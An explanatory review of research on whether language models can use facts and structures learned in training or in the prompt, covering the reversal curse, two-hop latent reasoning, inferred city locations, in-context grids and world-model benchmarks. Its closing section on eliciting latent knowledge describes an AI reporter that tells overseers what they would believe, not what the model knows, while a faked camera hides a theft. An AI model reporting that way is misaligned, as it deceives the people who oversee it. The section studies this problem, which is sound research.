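More varied training doesn't guarantee that a network will use what it learns later in every task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this by teaching a network about new places instead of new kinds of question. The world consists of 5,075 real cities, laid out on a flat map. Each city has a random number for a name, and the network never sees its coordinates. It learns from seven kinds of question, with a million examples of each:

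| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area that several others enclose? |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? |
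| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? |

Park first trained small transformers on one task each. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from all of them except the one trained on crossing, which failed to learn its task. But the networks arranged the cities differently. The one trained on angle spread them over a surface, while the one trained on distance arranged them along threads. Networks trained on two tasks resembled one another much more, even when they shared no task, and they could learn crossing when it was one of the two. A network trained on all seven tasks learned every one, and its cities formed a recognisable world map even without a probe.

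Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 questions about them, all from one task. The data also included some old questions so that the network would not forget what it had learned. If the network uses one map for all seven tasks, learning a new city's location from one task should let it answer questions about that city in the other six.

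After fine-tuning on angles, the network improved considerably on questions about Atlantis in all the other tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer distance questions about the new cities but didn't improve on any other task.

The distance questions contained more than enough information to locate the new cities. Three distances to known cities normally fix a point on a map, and the network had about a thousand examples for each new city. It could already answer the other six kinds of question about ordinary cities. A person who had worked out where the new cities were could have answered all six kinds about them too.

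Of the networks trained on a single task, the one trained on distances arranged its cities least like the others, so Park calls distance a divergent task. The more alike two single-task networks were, the more fine-tuning on one of those tasks tended to help with the other. This is strange because the fine-tuned network had trained on all seven tasks together and appeared to have a single map.

Adding a second task to the fine-tuning data didn't solve the problem when one of the two tasks was distance. The network did worse than after fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone, so the distance questions interfered with what it would otherwise have learned from the other task. With pairs that didn't include distance, the network did at least about as well as with the better task alone, as expected if the examples don't conflict.

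To look for an explanation in the activations, Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data had included distances as when it had not. The network seems to have stored the new cities outside its map, where the distance task could use them but the other tasks could not. A network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed it correctly, so the errors were not caused by its location in the middle of an ocean.

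A probe of the seven-task network finds an accurate map, and the network uses its knowledge of the original cities in all seven tasks. But someone judging what the network can do can't predict from the probe whether a fact the network learns later will end up on that map. Park describes this as a difference between the forward pass, in which the network computes answers, and the backward pass, in which training changes its weights.

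The experiment used small networks and artificial data. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. Park stresses that the link between divergence and interference is only a correlation. Distance was also the only clearly divergent task of the seven, so testing whether dissimilar representations predict this failure, or whether distance is just unusual, will require more such tasks.

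## Asking in words for what was learned in another form

Park's network learned about new cities from distance questions but couldn't use what it learned in its other tasks. It could take only seven kinds of question. A general language model accepts any question in words, so researchers can train it on facts in one form and ask about them in another. The prompt doesn't include the facts, so the model has to rely on what training stored in its weights. If the researchers invented the facts, they also know that the model was never trained on the answer to their question.

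### "A is B" and "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up people with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences that gave the name first for some people and the description first for others. A third group of people appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be turned around. Each group had 30 facts, written in 30 ways each. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly:

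| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so its trouble wasn't just in putting the answer into words. The result was much the same with larger datasets, other sizes of GPT-3 and a Llama model. Yet models can easily reverse a sentence linking a name to a description when it is in the prompt.

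Next-token prediction helps explain this. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to give the description a higher probability after the name, but doesn't train it to predict the name after the description. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) · P(name) / P(description)

A reasoner who kept these probabilities consistent would raise the left side after learning the fact. But a network computes each probability separately from its weights, and an update that changes one might not change the other.

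Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When given the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

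These models are now several years old, and researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text, also have this problem less, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why.

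But these remedies seem to work by training the model on the reverse question as well, in which case that question is no longer new to it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training objectives and found that a model learns to name an entity only if training requires it to predict that entity. Their probes suggest that successful models store the two directions as separate entries, not as one fact usable both ways. Much of this recent work uses controlled experiments to find the cause, so it is unclear how often the leading models of 2026 still fail to reverse a fact.

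### One biography or several

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same reversal failure in 2023, in models they trained from scratch on synthetic text. They also found that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer even a straightforward question about it. The training text included biographies of invented people, with details such as their birthdays and employers. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested the models on the rest.

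When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but mostly couldn't answer questions about the test group. They could answer if the training data retold each biography in different words and with the sentences in different orders.

A likely reason is that a single biography always gives the facts in the same order, so the model can learn to predict the employer from all the sentences before it. If the order keeps changing, the person's name is the only reliable clue, so the model has to connect the employer with the name, which is all that a question gives it.

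Varying the wording of facts in training isn't always enough for a model to answer questions about them. Berglund and colleagues wrote each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and description in the same order, and the models still failed questions that reversed that order.

### Two facts learned separately

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to recall who performed the song and then recall that person's spouse. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such two-step questions after fine-tuning them on invented facts. The models could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could also answer directly if the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt. But when the facts came from separate training documents and the models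 had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though they recalled each fact perfectly.

The missing step may be inside the model but go unused. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the linking entity, here the performer, but their higher layers often didn't use it. The representation of the performer then doesn't affect the answer to this question, although the model could use it if asked who performed the song.

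Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that small models trained from scratch can learn to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. However, the amount of training data they need grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The training objective may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, asked two-step questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They designed networks that run through their layers twice and pass the linking entity to the second run as if it were a new input token. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the new design got better at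 these questions and then worse, even though it could still recall both facts needed to answer them.

### Two-step questions in newer models

Large models have improved considerably at combining facts from their original training data. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested this in the blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. He asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and they had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

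| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt chose facts that rarely appear together in text, and always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-step questions correctly and Opus 4 answered 17%.

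Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to write the beginning of its answers and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would make its score too high.

Success also depends on the kind of fact that links the two steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that models did far better when the linking fact was a country than when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. A model may know hundreds of facts about France but connect few of them with 1984.

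In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) directly compared how well models combine facts stored in their weights and facts given in the prompt. They used only real facts that each model could recall separately, such as who directed "Jaws" and when that person was born. With written reasoning turned off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two such facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with similar but irrelevant ones, all three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time.

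These models can combine facts, but they have difficulty when the facts are stored in their weights. Smaller models may be unable to do so even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on what it calls arguably the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives three people's birth years and pairs each with someone else born in the same year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of this advantage.

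### Naming Paris from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about five cities identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". The questions were about each city's distance or compass direction from known cities. City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

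The researchers left out known cities less than 2,000 km from each unknown place, so that the model couldn't identify Paris from a nearby suburb. They also added errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results, so the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorised. Each unknown place had about 5,000 training examples, none of which named it or its country.

When asked which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the correct name 56% of the time. They could also use the answer to work out something else about the city. When asked to pick a common food there from five options, including four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

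The model had to combine many distances to identify Paris, so it did more than recall a sentence in another form. It apparently combined them during fine-tuning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it did no better than the baseline. In the experiments on reversal and two-step questions, by contrast, models did much better with the facts in the prompt.

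One explanation is that the model already had a representation of Paris, connected to its location, its country and its food. Fine-tuning only had to connect "City 50337" to that representation, which is an efficient way to predict the distances. The model can then answer questions about City 50337 much as it answers questions about Paris. It has no such earlier representation of Daphne Barrington.

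The choice of cities supports this explanation. When the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when it had distances to nearby places in Turkey. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose famous cities, so the 56% result is for favourable cases. The system prompt, the instructions given before every question, also told the model that the numbers stood for real cities around the world. Without this hint, the model would have had more possibilities to consider.

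### Functions and coins

Treutlein and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, each with a random name such as "rkadzu". Each training example gave one input and its output, and the model later had to define the function in Python. It often could, but the results were erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It did poorly on functions that combined multiplication and addition.

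The model could also work backwards from an output to the input, although it was trained only in the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it avoids the reversal problem here because it already knew how to invert functions. If it has identified the function as x + 14, it can subtract 14 from the output to get the input. It has no similar knowledge that would let it work out Daphne Barrington's name from the title of a film.

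In one test, no single training example gives much information. The researchers trained models on individual flips of four coins, two fair and two biased. For half of the models, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and for the other half, 80%. Telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all the models gave 0.8 the higher probability. But models trained on a 0.8 coin gave it a higher probability than models trained on a 0.7 coin did, and the researchers could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Training had therefore affected the probabilities even when the preferred answer was wrong. GPT-4 could also tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 could not.

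In the hardest version of the function task, the data came from two unnamed functions. The models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked to identify the functions, although they beat the baseline. A model that predicts its training data well therefore may not be able to describe the rule that generated it.

### A city built from pairs of places

These tests used real cities that were already in GPT-3.5's training data. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025, later published at the ACL 2026 conference), Xia, Chen and colleagues used an invented city, which the model could learn about only from the data they gave it. The city has 1,024 places on a 100 km by 100 km grid. They trained a small Qwen model, with 500 million parameters, on sentences that give the distance and compass bearing from one place to another.

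The distance and bearing from place i to place j together form an arrow, v(i, j). Anyone who knows two arrows that meet can work out a third:

v(i, k) = v(i, j) + v(j, k)

When the model trained on 80% of the pairs, its distances for the rest were off by 0.11% on average. When it trained on 40%, the error was 2.63%. The model had to fill in missing relations to answer, but it had already seen questions about distances and bearings worded the same way in training.

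In a further test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the model to say whether a place lay inside a circle or a triangle, but left out a quarter of the places. On the places left out, the model was right about 97% of the time for circles and 98% for triangles. These scores are hard to judge on their own because the researchers don't say how well a model would do by always answering "no". But the model did about as well on the places left out as on the others, which suggests that it could use their stored locations to answer a new kind of question once it had learned that question from other places.

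The model had more trouble with routes. The researchers trained it on the shortest routes between places and set aside 200 places for testing. When the training data included routes between these places and others, the model found the exact shortest route between two of the 200 places 83.63% of the time. When none of the training routes included the 200 places, it never found the exact shortest route, even though it had learned their distances and bearings earlier.

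The earlier training still helped. The routes for these unfamiliar places started about 5 km and ended about 10 km from the right points, compared with about 50 km for a model without that training. The model could locate the places roughly, but a route has to start on the right street. It also handled detours poorly, like the taxi models trained on shortest paths.

Xia and colleagues also compared two ways of training on distances. With ordinary next-token prediction, the model learned to predict every word, including place names, and a nonlinear probe could then locate a place from its name with an average error of 1.2 km. A model trained only on the answers to questions predicted unseen distances more accurately, with an error of 0.003%, but the probe's average error was 23 km. The information needed to answer may be outside the final-layer activations for the name, which the probe used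 as input. A large probe error therefore doesn't show that the model will answer inaccurately.

### Training on one question doesn't store the others

Lampinen and colleagues propose a general account of such failures, which they compare with the latent learning that Tolman studied in rats. Suppose a model trains on the sequence [x, t, f(x, t)], where x is a text, t is a question about it, and f(x, t) is the answer. The model has also learned from other texts to answer another kind of question, t′. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on x with t generally won't store the answer f(x, t′) in a form the model can use without x.

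In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", and the model trains on the question of whom Plato taught:

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model has stored the fact and can reverse such a sentence when it sees one. It fails only when it has to do both, recalling the fact and reversing it. A model can sometimes reach the answer by association instead. For example, a model that has never read that eagles have wings may infer it because eagles resemble other birds.

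To test the account, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about invented entities, along with the reverse of 19,800 of them. The models could answer questions about the remaining 200 facts in the order used in training, and could reverse facts given in the prompt. But they scored close to zero when asked to reverse those 200 facts from memory, even though they had been trained on the other 99% in both directions.

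Another test used codebooks that each translate 40 symbols into other symbols. For some codebooks, the training data listed the full translation but never used certain symbols in an encoded message. The models could recite the full list, and they could encode those symbols correctly when the list was in the prompt. Without the list in the prompt, they almost always failed to encode messages made of those symbols. This test isolates the failure better than reversal tests do, because encoding a symbol uses the translation in the same direction as the list gives it.

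A test in mazes was closer to the original experiments with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agents learned to find 15 of them. While learning, they often passed the other five but never had to go to them. Some agents learned by trial and error and others by imitating the best routes. Both kinds were much worse at finding the five objects than the 15 they had learned to find, although they sometimes found one of the five by exploring.

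### Bringing the original text back

If a model can use a fact in the prompt but not one in its weights, an obvious remedy is to look up the training text and put it in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, which seems to contribute to some kinds of latent learning in animals. They gave their models the relevant document along with some irrelevant ones, in both training and testing. The models then did very well on the reversals and codebooks they had failed before. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, so the improvement came from the relevant information, not just the longer input.

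The models also had to learn how to use the documents. When the researchers removed training examples that showed a fact and its reverse together, the models answered only about 12% of the held-out reversals correctly, even with the right document. Accuracy with codebooks was similarly low, at about 6%.

In the mazes, retrieval improved the results but left a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar targets. The agents that learned by imitation also needed earlier routes that began at or near their current position. Using such a route is much easier than planning one from memories of different parts of the maze, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that the agents could plan this way.

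The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, which avoids the difficult part of retrieval. A real system has to find the right text among many, and the question may share few words with it. Searching for "Aristotle" would find the sentence about Plato, but when a question requires several facts, its wording may not show which texts to look for.

### When does it work?

What the model had learned before fine-tuning seems to make the biggest difference. It had already learned about Paris, and it could already describe and invert the function x − 1. The people in the reversal experiments and the symbols in the codebooks had no such connections to earlier learning. Treutlein and colleagues' result is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' account if fine-tuning linked the city's number to a representation that the model could already use for many questions. But this explanation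 comes from comparing different experiments. A direct test would train the same model on distances to a famous city and to an invented one, then ask the same questions about both.

Varied training helps if the variation matches what the question requires. Training on shuffled biographies teaches a model to connect facts with a name, and training on text in both orders teaches it to answer in both directions. These methods work for facts that appear in varied forms, but the 200 missing reversals show that the benefit may not extend to other facts. A developer who wants a model to answer every question about a document would have to anticipate the kinds of question or let the model consult the document when answering.

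The evidence on model size is mixed. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides little information about how the two models differ. Two-step recall has improved greatly since GPT-4. But GPT-3's accuracy on reversed facts stayed near zero from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on two-step questions.

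Current models normally write out their reasoning, but most of these tests also prevent that. Written reasoning helps with two-step questions because the model can recall the linking fact and then read it back from its own text. It may help less with reversal, where the missing name is what the model can't recall. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could still list famous actors and recall each one's mother, but this would work only if the list included Tom Cruise.

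## Using a structure learned within the prompt

A model can easily reverse "Plato taught Aristotle" when that sentence is in the prompt. A prompt can also contain a structure without stating it, and the model then has to work out the structure to answer questions about it.

### Sixteen words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated everyday words at random on a grid, such as this one:

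| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | sand | math | bird |
| Row 2 | car | milk | river | box |
| Row 3 | wing | lamp | city | rope |
| Row 4 | coin | tree | desk | salt |

The researchers then moved at random from each word to one of its neighbours and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words they passed, for example "apple, sand, milk, river, city, lamp, wing, car". The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

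The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 words of the walk and reduced the averages to two dimensions. After a long enough walk, the sixteen points formed the grid. In another test, they put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of a ring. Their activations were close together in an early layer, presumably because both words name fruits, but were on opposite sides by layer 26.

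They measured how well the activations matched the grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. E reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, which suggests that the model first infers the grid and then uses it.

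Park and colleagues also tried moving the last word to another place on the grid by editing its activations in those two dimensions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new place 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. Editing three dimensions raised the figure to 68%. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests the grid has some effect on the predictions.

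### A map or a copying rule?

The model can predict the next word without a grid. If "sand" came after "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "sand" the next time it reaches "apple". Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that this rule explains the model's success. Switching off the attention heads that do this copying made the predictions much worse.

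The grid could then be a by-product of this copying, which requires a model to combine the activations for each word with information about the word before it. The activations for "sand" would come to include some information about "apple", and vice versa, so the activations for neighbouring words would become more alike even if the model never used the resulting map.

To check for copying, Park and colleagues calculated how fast accuracy would rise if the model only needed to see a word once or twice. Neither predicted curve matched the model's actual accuracy, which rules out two simple versions of copying but not one that needs more repetition. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on a six-by-six grid, using short walks that had not appeared in the prompt, and concluded that the model doesn't rely on copying alone.

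Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, reach a similar conclusion. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in Llama-3.1-8B's activations at once, in separate dimensions. They also replaced the last word's activations in a ring prompt with those from a grid prompt. In late layers, this made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared in the ring prompt. But those pairs may have appeared in the grid prompt, so the inserted activations could already have contained a next word that the model had copied from earlier in that prompt. This possibility weakens the experiment as evidence for a map.

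### A few tokens later

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, they gave the models random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

In the first experiment, the models still had to predict the next word. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second.

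The activations matched the grid about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second. Extending the walks to 1,500 words didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert when the model has to use them later.

The copying explanation also suggests that the models may have made little use of the grid in either version, and that the delay may only have disrupted their copying. When the walk ends in "apple" and the model continues immediately, the copying heads can match that word to earlier cases of "apple". If a few formatting tokens come in between, the model first has to identify the word the walk ended on.

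### Two steps down

In the second experiment, the model can't answer by simple copying. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as "sand → lamp" and "math → city", and then a new word, such as "apple". The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "wing". No step of the walk goes from "apple" to "wing", so the model has to combine information from the walk about several words.

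Lepori and colleagues also tested "one step down", where the walk does contain the answer. A model that ignores the rule and picks any neighbour at random would often be right:

| Layout | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour, "one step down" |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| Four-by-four grid | 33.3% |
| Five-by-five grid | 31.2% |

The models did poorly throughout. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for both rules on the four-by-four grid. For "one step down", 40% is little better than guessing a neighbour.

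The 40% for "two steps down" is also less impressive than it looks. A four-by-four grid has only eight such pairs, and six of them appeared in the prompt, using twelve of the grid's sixteen words. A model that ruled out those twelve and the word in the question, then picked at random from the remaining three, would be right a third of the time without any information about the grid's layout.

Accuracy was usually much higher when Lepori and colleagues gave the models each word's coordinates on the grid directly, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid with both rules. This suggests that learning the rule was not the models' main difficulty.

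The researchers then compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the examples of the rule. The Dirichlet energy, adjusted for the overall spread of the activations, was higher in the examples. This means the activations for words like "sand" and "apple" reflected their places on the grid less well in the examples, even though the model needed those places to work out the rule. Noisier averages may explain part of this difference, because most words appear less often in the examples.

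Lepori and colleagues infer that the grid was inert from the models' errors and the weaker geometry. They didn't test whether editing the grid while the models applied the rule would change the answers.

### Solved examples from other grids

The models might have failed because they didn't connect the walk to the rule. Lepori and colleagues tested this by repeating the walk and examples three times with the same words in the same places, but the models still did poorly.

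Matsutani and colleagues had more success in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, published in September 2026. They put up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier grid. Accuracy rose on all five layouts for all three Qwen3 models in the main tests. Demonstrations helped even when their layout differed from the one in the question.

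The demonstrations made the model's answers depend more on its map, but they didn't improve the map itself. A probe identified which words were neighbours about equally well with or without the demonstrations. To measure how much the answers depended on the map, the researchers erased the dimensions that the probe used and compared the damage with that from erasing the same number of random dimensions. Relative to the random erasure, erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more when the prompt included demonstrations.

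The model's representations of the words in the examples of the rule also came to reflect the grid better. Lepori and colleagues had found that the representation of the grid degraded in those words. In later layers, the model paid relatively more attention to the walk and less to the examples. This is good evidence that a model can make little use of a representation with one prompt and more use of it with another. But Matsutani and colleagues say that part of the improvement may come from shortcuts such as ruling out words. They also had the model choose only among the words on the grid, which is easier than producing an answer freely.

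### Writing the grid out

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to rely on a map in its activations. It can build one in text and then read it back. For the grid above, it could find the word two steps below "apple" as follows:

1. List the neighbours of "apple" from the walk: "sand" and "car".
2. List their other neighbours: "math" and "milk" for "sand", "milk" and "wing" for "car".
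3. Discard "milk". It is next to both "sand" and "car", so it lies diagonally from "apple". This leaves "math" and "wing".
4. Use the example "sand → lamp". Since "apple" is next to "sand", its answer must be next to "lamp". "Wing" is, and "math" isn't.

Each step needs only facts the model can look up in the prompt or in what it has already written. The procedure never uses the shape a researcher would find in the activations. A correct answer from a reasoning model therefore doesn't show that the model has started to use an inert representation, because it may have worked out the same structure again from the text.

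Lepori and colleagues gave the task, with walks of 1,500 words, to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Most could predict the next word after a delay. Some also did fairly well with the one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

When the researchers described the grid directly, both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly, so their difficulty was in recovering the grid from the walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient because they could pass it without placing any word correctly on the grid. Telling the models the grid's size raised their accuracy on the rule questions, but not to 100%.

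Gemini 2.5 Pro generally performed worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, as one would expect if it was working out the structure in text. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning at all, especially at predicting the next word in line-shaped structures. Lepori and colleagues speculate that removing the written reasoning forced Flash to rely on its activations instead of faulty reasoning.

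### Exploring first and answering later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a procedure in which systems explore a world for themselves before they face a question about it. A model given a walk, by contrast, has no choice about what it sees. The paper's benchmark, AutumnBench, applies WorldTest to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, including simple games and simulations of things like growing plants.

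During exploration, a system can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait or reset the world. It has no goal and gets no reward. It then faces one of three kinds of task:

- It watches a sequence with part of the picture hidden and chooses what the hidden part looks like at the end, from six options.
- It interacts with the world until one of the rules changes, and has to say when that happened.
- It has to bring part of the world into a given arrangement.

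Each world has one task of each kind, for a total of 129 tasks. Before exploring, a system learns which kind of task to expect, so it can prepare, but it doesn't know the particular question.

| Model | Overall | Hidden part | Changed rule | Reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
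| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

The human score was 90.2%, based on 517 people. Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem to exclude people who made little effort, so the score is higher than a typical participant's. Each model had only one attempt. The gap between the human and model scores is large even allowing for these differences.

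Some of the model scores are close to chance. A random guess at the hidden part is right one time in six. A program that acted at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than every model except Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, which the researchers added later, is the newest model in the table, and stronger models have come out since.

The August newsletter *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer test, DiG-bench, in which models have to discover how unfamiliar games work. Frontier models succeeded 20% of the time on its Tier 7, where individual people reached 100%. Clark expects models to match people on the test by the middle of 2027.

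Part of the difference between people and models on AutumnBench seems to come from how they explore. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, but together made up less than 7% for every model in the original comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset, which makes it easier to see what a single change does.

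In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet noted that the left key moved a blue square to the right and the other three arrow keys moved it to the left. During the test, the square moved while nobody pressed a key. Warrier and colleagues found that models often kept to their original rules in such cases, even after identifying observations that contradicted them.

Knowing the rules perfectly wasn't enough either without a method suited to the question. The researchers also tested a program that could run each world's true rules any number of times, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of task. To reach a goal, for example, it tried out sequences of actions only up to ten steps ahead, so it could fail when the solution was longer.

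## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers could score models on hidden grids and invented worlds because they knew the right answers. People who rely on a capable AI system will also want to ask it about things they can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases, a problem known as ELK.

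### A diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a plan of action for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many plans and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

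The predictor presumably has to represent the trick to predict that video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator answers from the predictor's representation of the vault, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

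| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss. If the people who write the labels make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

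### Choosing between reporters that fit equally well

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They define an honest answer as the one that the model itself considers most probable. If the question is about Y and the model has observed o, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

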